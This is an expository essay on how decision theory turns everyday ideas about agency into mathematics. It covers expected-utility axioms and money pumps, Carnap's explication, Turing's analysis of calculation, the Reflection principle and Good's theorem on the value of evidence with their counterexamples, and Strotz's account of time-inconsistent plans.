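# Turning everyday ideas about agency into mathematics: how it is done, what it adds and what it loses

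## What it means to make an everyday idea exact

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which usually means a person. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians all work on the subject, and much of it grew out of everyday remarks, such as that people change their minds or that it helps to look before deciding. Formalising such a remark means replacing it with definitions and axioms exact enough to prove theorems from. An axiom is a condition that the theorist sets at the start, and a theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by logic alone.

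### From rankings to numbers

The basic notion is preference. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the agent, and A ≻ B means that A is strictly better. If an agent can rank every pair of options in a finite set without loops, then we can give each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. This assignment of numbers is called a utility function.

Numbers of this kind record only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses. The first leads to an outcome numbered 2 or one numbered 4, and the second to an outcome numbered 0 or one numbered 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the outcome numbered 5 is the best of the four, so renumbering it 10 keeps the order the same. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second toss looks better,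 even though what the agent wants hasn't changed.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices between gambles to measure desire in numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. Suppose someone would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok is at 3/4. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok is at 4. For the same reason, these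 numbers can't be compared between people. Two people can both have exactly the first scale above, even if one longs to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

All this takes for granted that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. Why should she? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit a formula of a certain form. Their axioms concern preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries:

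- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A ≽ B, then a chance *p* of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance *p* of B, with C otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected value always matches her ranking of lotteries. The function is unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. None of the axioms involves utility, averaging or how strongly anyone wants anything. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities either, since the formula only describes her ranking.

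The axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death to gain ten dollars. Many people say they would not, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence requires that a part two lotteries share not affect which is better. This seems harmless in the abstract, but in the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate it without seeming foolish.

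Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence, although their argument relied on it. According to Bleichrodt et al., they mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries as though each class were a single lottery, which is legitimate only if independence holds. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report "great confusion" over its absence until Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. Readers could find the missing premise because the rest of the argument was exact.

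Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with known odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to rely on her own credence, or degree of belief, that the weather will hold. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a richer set of axioms yields credences along with utilities. The idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

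### The money pump

Transitivity has a more direct defence, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

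Preferences that are each sensible on their own can form such a loop. In another of Gustafsson's cases, a coffee drinker prefers less sugar when he can't taste the difference. He can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so he prefers one to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and there he prefers three.

An obvious objection is that a candidate who foresaw the later offers would avoid the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work out that she would accept the first trade and refuse the second. If she ever held B, she would pay to swap it for A, so giving up C for B would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse to part with C. Knowing this, she can treat the dean's opening offer as a choice between A and C, and she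 takes C. The pump fails because she trades only once and keeps a contract she prefers to her original one.

She still loses money under a different schedule of offers, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave her in peace with A. If she refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C in exchange for A. The dealing stops as soon as she accepts anything. Again she reasons from the end. Offered C for A, she would take it. So when he offers B, she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and she prefers A, even slightly poorer, to B. Her foresight thus leads her to pay for a contract that she could have kept for nothing. If differences of a cent don't change her preferences, she loses more than a million dollars in a longer schedule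 of the same type.

Rabinowicz had already published a money pump against far-sighted agents in 2000, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent turns down. That version requires the agent to keep trusting herself to choose rationally even after she has made an irrational move, which is a strong assumption. The upfront version needs a much weaker one because every rational move ends the dealing.

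There are still ways to resist the argument, and the exact version makes it easy to see what each requires. The candidate might be resolute, forming a plan and sticking to it whatever she later prefers. She might insist that "A, when I could have kept A for free" is a different outcome from plain A. She might reject the assumption that a choice depends only on what she can still reach. Gustafsson argues against these responses. He also thinks that similar money pumps support the other axioms of expected utility theory, except for continuity, where he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

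### Clarify, then replace

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, called this sort of work explication and described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum, that serves some stated purpose better.

Making an everyday idea exact takes two phases, which Brun (2015) describes in detail in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. In the first, clarifying phase, one separates the meanings of the word and collects cases to which it clearly does or doesn't apply. For example, someone interested in what makes a sentence true sets aside the sense of "true" in "true friend". This phase uses ordinary, imprecise language because nothing better is available yet. In the second phase, one introduces the new concept, with explicit rules for its use.

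Carnap's stock example is the word "fish". A fishmonger's or sailor's notion of a fish may take in whales. Biologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which leaves whales out. Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- **Similarity.** One can use the new concept in place of the old where it matters. Losing the whales is allowed.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept settle cases that the old one left vague.
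- **Fruitfulness.** One can state more general laws, or prove more theorems, with the new concept than with the old.
- **Simplicity.** If two candidates do equally well on the rest, take the simpler.

Astronomers did the same with "planet" in 2006. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts how they settled on a definition after the discovery of more and more bodies resembling the known planets. Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight bodies qualified, and Pluto stopped counting as a planet, much as the whale had stopped counting as a fish.

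Sometimes most of the progress comes from the clarifying phase. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that "confirms" was being used in two senses, "adds support to" and "makes likely". A test result that raises the probability that a patient has some disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis in the first sense but not the second. Some of the truisms hold for added support and others for high probability, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows once the two senses are separated.

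A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, and it is wrong if it misreports that use. A philosophical analysis can also be wrong, because it is meant to state what a concept already contains. An explication differs from both because the old concept is too vague to determine a single replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, stresses that there is no "correct" explicatum and that several can coexist for different purposes. Peter Strawson complained that explication only changes the subject. An empirical model, by contrast, is meant to predict what people do, and it fails when they do something else.

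How "preference" is defined affects whether a person's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many economists identify a person's preferences with what she would choose. Completeness is then automatic, because faced with two options she must end up choosing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, which makes completeness doubtful. Someone might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and it is hard to see what rule of reason she has broken.

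A theory of how one ought to choose is an explication of "rational". It replaces the vague idea of coherent preferences with an exact one and adds that a rational agent's preferences will fit it. An economist may use the same formula as an empirical model of shoppers, and then shoppers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A refute the model. They don't refute the theory of how one ought to choose, just as people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. A case where someone breaks an axiom and, after careful thought, still seems to be doing nothing wrong does count against that theory, but such evidence is much harder to weigh than a failed prediction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they fit the formula. The claim that anyone should obey the axioms needs a separate argument, and the money pump is meant to provide one.

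### Turing's calculating clerk

Perhaps the most successful explication of the twentieth century is that of calculation. The mathematician David Hilbert had posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, of finding a general method to determine whether any given formula of a certain system of logic is provable. Anyone who found a method would only need to present it and check that it works, but proving that none exists requires saying what counts as a method, and nobody had done that conclusively.

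Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what a person calculating on paper (whom he calls a "computer") can do in a single step. He took the paper to be one long strip of squares, since calculation doesn't need a second dimension. The number of symbols must be finite, because some of an infinite number would differ too little for anyone to tell apart. The person can take in only a few squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them digit by digit. The person's attention can also move only a limited distance along the strip in one step. The person has only finitely many relevant states of mind, because some of an infinite number would be too similar to keep distinct. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

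"State of mind" is awkward to build mathematics on, and Turing offered a way to avoid it. He imagined that the person does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, leaving a written note on how to continue. The note, which is just more symbols, does everything that the state of mind did.

A machine can now do the person's work. It has a tape of squares, looks at one square at a time, and follows a finite table. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end:

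1. In state 1, print 0, move right, go to state 2.
2. In state 2, move right, go to state 3.
3. In state 3, print 1, move right, go to state 4.
4. In state 4, move right, go to state 1.

The machine prints its digits on alternate squares of the tape, and more complicated machines use the squares between for rough notes. Any machine's table of instructions is a finite string of symbols, so one can code it as a whole number. Turing used this to design a universal machine that, given the coded table of any other machine, computes what that machine computes.

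The same coding leads to the unsolvable problem, which is to decide from a machine's number whether the machine will print digits for ever or at some point stop printing them. Suppose a general test could decide this. Then a machine could carry out the test, and one could build a larger machine, H, around it. H applies the test to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and counts those that belong to machines that print for ever. When H reaches the *n*th such number, it computes the first *n* digits of that machine's output and prints the *n*th as its own next digit. Each of these tasks comes to an end, so H prints for ever.

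But H is a machine, so it has a number too, and H eventually reaches that number. The test must pass it, because H prints for ever. Suppose it is the *n*th number to pass. H must then compute the *n*th digit of its own output, which is the digit it is about to write. Its only instruction for finding that digit is to compute what it will write, so H gets stuck and never writes it. This contradicts the test's result, so no such test exists.

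From here Turing showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then constructed for each machine a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A general method for deciding provability would therefore also decide which machines print a 0, so no such method exists and Hilbert's problem has no solution.

Turing's premises about eyesight, memory and squared paper led to the unexpected result that there are precise questions no general method can answer. His explication does very well on Carnap's criteria. It is simple because it uses only a handful of operations, and a table of instructions is about as exact as a description can be. It has also been fruitful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* counts his work as the foundation of computer science. Its similarity to the everyday idea is more open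 to doubt, since a real clerk runs out of paper and patience, and Turing did not claim to have proved that his machines capture everything people would call calculation. He wrote that all arguments for this are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

Turing had more than intuition to support his definition. He showed that his machines can compute large classes of familiar numbers, including π and *e*. He also outlined a proof that his definition was equivalent to Alonzo Church's recently published definition of "effective calculability", which looked nothing like his. When people start from different places and arrive at the same concept, that is good evidence that the vague idea already referred to something definite. It is an open question whether the same is true of agency.

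## Expecting to change one's mind

A farmer who thinks there may be water under her field has ordered a survey, and she says she is sure it will convince her that there is. Her neighbour asks why she isn't convinced already, then. He is relying on a general idea about belief, that someone who expects to be convinced should be convinced now. This idea is simple enough to take through every stage of formalising: collecting cases, choosing variables, writing an equation, deriving consequences, testing them on hard cases and repairing whatever fails.

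### From a remark to an equation

The neighbour's remark seems right about the farmer, but it doesn't fit every case. If the farmer has reason to predict what the survey will find, she should already take that reason into account today. However, a man who is 95% sure that his keys are in a drawer expects to be certain of it in a minute, when he opens the drawer, and he would still be wrong to be certain now. The remark fits even worse if he expects that getting drunk will convince him he sings beautifully.

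The keys example shows that "expects" is ambiguous. The man thinks he will probably become more confident, but he also sees a small chance that the drawer will be empty and his confidence will fall sharply. An exact version of the remark has to count both possibilities, so it should use an average. Someone's expected later credence is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is.

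Let H be the claim that there is water and E the claim that the survey is favourable. The farmer's credence in H is P(H) = 0.3, and her credence in E is P(E) = 0.4. Her credence in H given E, written P(H|E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Suppose P(H|E) = 0.6 and P(H|not E) = 0.1. We also need a rule for how she changes her mind, and the standard one is conditionalization, or updating by Bayes' rule. When she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H is her old P(H|E).

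The remark now becomes an equation:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

This follows from the definitions. The probability that there is water and the survey is favourable is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability that there is water and the survey isn't favourable is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. These add up to 0.3, her credence today that there is water. Since she conditionalizes, her credence after the survey will be 0.6 if it is favourable and 0.1 if it isn't, so the same sum is her expected later credence.

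This simple arithmetic explains the case of the keys. The man has a 95% chance of gaining 5 points of confidence and a 5% chance of losing 95, so his expected change is zero. He can therefore think it very likely that he will become more confident without having any reason to be more confident now. It also follows that nobody who conditionalizes can plan an inquiry that is certain to strengthen her belief. For example, if a favourable survey would raise the farmer's credence, an unfavourable one must lower it.

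A question set in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.401 Proseminar in Philosophy* describes a gun owner who would like to believe, rationally, that gun control laws do little to reduce violent crime. He knows that some studies support this and others oppose it, and he plans to read only the supporting ones. This seems like a way to get the belief he wants, and he predicts that he will end up more confident. But he already knew that such studies existed and that he would read nothing else, so the fact that each one supports theesired conclusion gives him no new evidence. He can learn only how good the studies are, and they may turn out weaker than he assumed. If he still predicts a rise in confidence, he must be expecting to forget how he chose his reading, or to make too little allowance for it.

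Theorists have adapted this reasoning to values that an agent expects to revise. A related argument limits how much two people can keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions.

### Why it pays to look first

We can use the same numbers to show why the farmer should wait for the survey before she drills. Suppose drilling is worth +10 to her if there is water and −5 if there isn't, and not drilling is worth 0. The expected utility of drilling is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 after a favourable survey and 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 after an unfavourable one.

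| | Favourable survey (probability 0.4) | Unfavourable survey (probability 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 4 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Don't drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides now, she must choose one row and take its average. Her better choice is not to drill, which is worth 0. If she waits for the survey, she can choose the better entry in each column, drilling only if the survey is favourable. This is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 1.6 units of utility to see the survey first.

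In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, presents the proof as a comparison between deciding now and looking first. Deciding now is worth the highest expected utility among the available options. To value looking first, we take the highest expected utility after each possible finding and average these, weighted by how likely each finding is. This average can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still choose the same option whatever they find.

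Evidence raises expected utility only if it might change what the agent does. If a dry hole cost the farmer 20 instead of 5, drilling would be worth −2 even after a favourable survey. The survey could still double her credence that there is water, but she wouldn't drill whatever the result, so the survey would be worth nothing.

Versions of this theorem predate Good's. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had already proved one, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s on two manuscript pages he never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a neglected 1931 paper.

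Ramsey's version is a graph, which here plots the value of the farmer's best option against her credence in water. The graph is flat at 0 up to a credence of 1/3, because her best option there is not to drill, and then rises in a straight line to 10 at a credence of 1. It never bends downwards, so a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The survey would leave her at a credence of either 0.1, where the value is 0, or 0.6, where it is 4. At her present credence of 0.3, the line joining those two points has a height of 1.6 while the graph is at 0, and this gap is the value of looking.

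The value of looking first is the point on the joining line directly above her expected later credence. By the equation from the previous section, her expected later credence equals her credence today. Without this equality, nothing would guarantee that looking helps.

The picture also shows that it doesn't matter how her credence changes. Someone who glimpses a thing in poor light may become more confident of what she saw without becoming certain, and so has no definite E on which to conditionalize. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's result holds for people who follow it. Skyrms extends the result to someone who makes no new observation and only thinks, as long as she regards the coming change in her credences as a way of learning. He writes this condition as an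 equation between her present and later credences, which philosophers had already been arguing over for some years.

### Trusting a later self

Bas van Fraassen had proposed it in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will", as a requirement of rationality. He named it Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

In words, her present credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be r, should also be r. She should treat her later self as an expert. Her credence today should therefore equal her expected later credence. The farmer satisfies the principle because she can reach a credence of 0.6 only by seeing a favourable survey, and her credence in water given a favourable survey is 0.6. But the principle does not refer to evidence or conditionalization, and it applies however the later credence comes about.

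Van Fraassen defended it with a relative of the money pump, which philosophers call a Dutch book: a set of bets that an agent finds fair one by one and that together are certain to lose her money. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, breaks arguments of this type into three premises:

1. If someone's credence in a claim is *p*, she should regard *p* × $100 as a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.
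2. If she violates the proposed norm, then by that standard she will find every bet in some Dutch book fair.
3. If her credences approve a Dutch book, they are incoherent.

The second premise is mathematical. Suppose a football supporter gives her team a 50% chance of winning on Saturday. She has a 50% chance of going to a rally on Friday, and she knows that rallies make her overconfident. If she goes, she will come home 80% sure of a win. On Thursday, she still thinks a win is 50% likely on the supposition that she will be 80% sure on Friday night, which violates Reflection.

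A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can make her lose $15 whether or not she goes to the rally. On Thursday he pays her $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the team wins, and they agree to cancel the sale unless she is 80% sure of a win on Friday night. She also bets him $15, at even odds, that she will be that sure. Both bets are fair by her own credences. If she goes to the rally, he sells the ticket back to her for $80, which by then also seems fair to her. She loses $30 on the ticket whoever wins the match, and wins only $15 on the side bet. If she stays at home, they cancel the sale and she loses the $15 side bet.

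This construction works against anyone who violates Reflection, given some modest conditions. She must now give some chance to her later credence in A being r, have a definite credence in A on the supposition that it will be r, and still have a definite credence in A later. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that she would foresee the loss and refuse Thursday's bets, much as the candidate in the previous section saw through the dean's first series of trades. Briggs finds Skyrms's answer to them compelling.

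David Christensen gave a more damaging case in 1991. He imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone is certain that she is about to take it. Then she is certain that her later credence in being able to fly will be 0.99, so by Reflection her credence should be 0.99 now. That is plainly wrong, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

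In the same year, William Talbott published a case that doesn't involve drugs. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner knows that she will forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. Her later credence that she had spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1. Under Reflection, she should adopt that credence now, while she is still eating the spaghetti.

In a later example by Frank Arntzenius, the agent doesn't even forget anything. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. Suppose he goes through the mountains. While he is looking at them, he knows that his credence that he saw them will fall from 1 to 1/2 when he arrives, because he will have no way of telling his real memories from false ones.

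Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most such cases resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be in his right mind when he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen still defended a more general form of the principle, but with an argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

### Finding the missing condition

Dropping Reflection and the argument for it is difficult because nearly the same argument supports conditionalization, or updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose the farmer's credence in water given a favourable survey is 0.6, but she plans to jump to 0.9 if she gets one. A bookmaker can buy from her, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if there is water, with the sale cancelled if the survey is unfavourable. If the survey is favourable, he can sell the ticket back to her for $90. Adding a side bet on the survey guarantees that she loses $12 whatever the result. If such arguments prove nothing,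 the usual defence of Bayes' rule is in doubt, and so is the rule itself, which both the equation and Good's theorem relied on.

Christensen was willing to give up all arguments that depend on bets made at different times. In his view, someone who believes a thing today and its opposite tomorrow is no more incoherent than two people who disagree. Briggs answers that a person has to reason and plan over time, so her earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers would. Skyrms (1993) had argued that the mistake was to compare today's credences directly with later ones. He held that her strategy for updating has to be coherent, that is, what she would come to believe in response to each thing she might learn. Such a strategy allows her to change her mind by any amount.

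Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it. Qualified Reflection says that an agent's credences should satisfy van Fraassen's equation if she is certain of two things:

- **She will update properly.** Whatever she learns, her later credences will be the ones that conditionalization recommends.
- **Her evidence will be true.** If she comes to be certain of a piece of evidence, it will be a fact.

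Briggs also makes three idealising assumptions. The agent knows her own present credences, she can be reasonably certain that conditionalization is the right way to update, and the things she might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them will be the whole of what she learns. Given all this, the equation follows from the axioms of probability. The agent can reach a later credence of r in A only by learning something true that makes A probable to degree r, according to her present credences. Several things might do this, but each makes A probable to degree r, so the average of those probabilities is also r.

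Someone about to take LSQ expects either to overrate her evidence or to acquire false evidence, so she fails one condition or the other. The spaghetti eater and the traveller both expect to end up less confident than their total evidence warrants. The principle therefore no longer tells any of them to adopt the later credence, and the same is true for the drinker who expects to admire his own singing.

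The two conditions don't rule out one of the supposed counterexamples, which Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. If she expects the evidence against her hypothesis to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, she meets both conditions. Briggs concludes that she should lower her confidence now, before the evidence arrives, and admits that some readers will find this hard to accept. The neighbour used the same reasoning with the farmer, except that the farmer expected to become convinced of something rather than to doubt it.

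Hardly anyone can be *certain* that she will update properly, so on its own the qualified principle would rarely apply. Briggs therefore adds a version that allows for error:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to overshoot what her evidence will support. In Maher's example, the magician Persi is about to report the result of a fair coin toss, and he is so persuasive that his listener will be certain of whatever he says. She is now only 90% sure that he knows the result, and thinks that otherwise he will guess. If he says heads, the chance that the coin landed heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.95. Her later credence of 1 will be too high by D = 0.05, so on the supposition that she will become certain of heads, her credence in heads now should be 0.95. With LSQ, the correction cancels the whole effect of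 the prediction, and her credence that she can fly stays where it was.

Anyone whose credences obey the axioms of probability satisfies this last formula, because D is defined to make it true. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also follows from the axioms alone and is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. The formula also explains why someone might obey Reflection by luck. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock had imagined a "Rational Joe" who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. His errors cancel on average, so D is 0, even though he doesn't expect to get any particular case right.

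The football supporter still loses her $15, though. Briggs explains that a Dutch book can expose either of two faults, incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, since her beliefs can't all be true, while someone who merely suspects that she holds two such beliefs is doubting herself, perhaps with excellent reason. To tell which fault a set of bets exposes, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the person's beliefs are different. If the supporter stays at home, she has made only Thursday's two bets, which would have won her $65 if she had gone to the rally and the team had lost. Her loss is certain only because of what she believes about her own future beliefs, so Briggs classes it as self-doubt. The farmer's third bet depends on the survey's result. As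 long as she can't mistake her evidence, Briggs counts her as losing in every possible situation, which makes her plan incoherent.

This part of the account is more open to dispute than the repaired principle, which Briggs derives without relying on bets. But it fits the cases. The farmer can avoid her loss by changing her plan for the survey. The supporter may have nothing to correct on Thursday except perhaps her intention to go to the rally.

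### When looking makes things worse

Good's theorem depends on many of the same conditions. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent is certain to update by conditionalization and then to choose whatever is best by her new credences. In his counterexample, borrowed from *Star Trek*, the villain Khan is about to put a worm into the agent's brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes. If this happened to the farmer, a favourable survey would lower her credence to 0.1 and she would not drill, while an unfavourable one would raise it to 0.6 and she would. Looking first would then be worth 0.6 × (−3.5) = −2.1, so she would do better to decide now. Her expected later credence would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4, but her credence today is 0.3, so the equation fails along with the theorem.

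Looking at something can also change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs to use it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

Looking can change what other people do as well. Imagine two farmers with fields on opposite sides of a river. They know that exactly one field will flood this year, and each thinks the chances are even. A full harvest is worth 10 to either of them, half a harvest is worth 7 and no harvest is worth 0. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 7, whereas without an agreement each can expect 5. Suppose that, before they agree, one of them can find out for free which field will flood. If she does it secretly, she can share when her own field will flood and refuse when it won't, which is worth 8.5 on average. But if her neighbour sees her look, he will realise that she would offer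 to share only if her own field were going to flood. He turns her down, and she is back to 5. The same information is therefore worth 1.5 to her if nobody knows she has it and −2 if her neighbour does. The table for the survey could not show this effect, because it gave drilling the same value whether or not the survey had been done.

An evidential decision theorist may refuse free information when someone has predicted what he will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected him to take an open box containing $1,000 as well. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, so it favours taking only the closed box. Skyrms adds a free peek inside the closed box, and supposes that the predictions are just as accurate for people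 who peek. After looking, the agent will take both boxes, since he gets $1,000 more that way whatever he has seen. Peeking is therefore a sign that the predictor left the closed box empty, so an evidential decision theorist will decline to peek.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and Skyrms argued that the theorem can hold under it. Schwarz disagrees and offers a counterexample. A reliable predictor has predicted whether an agent will look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If the prediction was that she would look, the predictor put $1 in a black box, and otherwise $2 in a white box. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If she does look, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. Before she looks, she thinks there is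 a 50% chance that the black box contains $1, and looking can't change what is in it, so the expected payoff of looking is 50 cents. She therefore prefers not to know about the weather, although it has nothing to do with the money.

In Schwarz's simplest case, which involves no predictor, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would prefer the novel for its suspense. She can first read a summary that names the villain. If she does, she will no longer want the novel and will settle for the biography. One can reply that reading the summary wasn't free, since it spoiled the suspense. This saves the theorem, but "free" must then mean much more than the absence of a fee. It must also mean that what she learns doesn't change how much any of her options is worth to her in a given state of the world.

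Schwarz traces the problem to the assumption, also one of Briggs's idealisations, that the things the reader might learn form a partition. "The butler did it" and "the niece did it" can belong to a partition, since exactly one of them is true. But a reader who learns that the butler did it also learns that she now knows who did it, and this knowledge spoils the book. Once we add "and she knows it" to each proposition, the propositions no longer cover every possibility, because all of them are false if she never reads the summary. Schwarz thinks the same is true of every realistic case of learning something.

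## Plans that a later self will not keep

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Most people know a more ordinary version of his problem. Someone decides on Sunday to go running before work on Monday, but she already suspects that when the alarm rings she will want to stay in bed. Her preference will change even though she learns nothing new overnight, since she knew on Sunday that the morning would be cold and dark. The change is temporary, because if she stays in bed, by Monday evening she will wish she had gone.

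### Discounting by distance

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who makes the best plan he can today will still follow it later, even if everything turns out as he expected. He concluded that people generally won't. Strotz thought that nobody had analysed this problem before, and he took Ulysses's instructions to his crew as the paper's epigraph.

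In his model, a person gives each date *t* a utility u(*t*) for what he will enjoy then. He multiplies it by a weight λ, which depends on how far away the date is. If today is date τ, he wants the plan with the highest total of

λ(*t* − τ) × u(*t*)

over all dates, where λ(0) = 1. Most people give distant dates less weight, which economists call discounting the future.

It matters that λ depends on how far away a date is and not on the date itself. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, and this reason is as good in March as in August. But if he gives the champagne little weight because September is a long way off, the weight will grow as September approaches.

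Suppose a man has $120 to spend on a three-day holiday. He gives today a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 1/2. His utility is logarithmic, so spending 1% more on a given day adds the same amount of utility however much he was already spending. His best plan is to divide the money in proportion to the weights, which means spending $60, $30 and $30. On the second morning he has $60 left. The second day is now "today", so its weight has risen to 1, while the third day's weight is still 1/2. He therefore spends $40 instead of the $30 he had planned, which leaves $20 for the third day.

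Economists call such a person time-inconsistent, because his later self will prefer to abandon the plan he now likes best. Strotz called him a "spendthrift" if he doesn't foresee this. Strotz remarked that the word had previously had no meaning in utility theory and that his model "explicated" it. Carnap used the same term for this kind of work.

According to Strotz, all of a person's selves agree only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that each day counts for the same fraction *k* of the day before it. A plan for dividing something between two dates depends only on their relative weights. If the nearer of two consecutive days is *s* days away, their relative weight is λ(*s* + 1)/λ(*s*). Tomorrow, when both days are one day closer, it will be λ(*s*)/λ(*s* − 1). If he is never to change his mind, these two ratios must be equal for every *s*, since any pair of days moves through all the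 distances in turn. So the ratio is always the same number *k*, and because λ(0) = 1, λ(*s*) = *k*^*s*.

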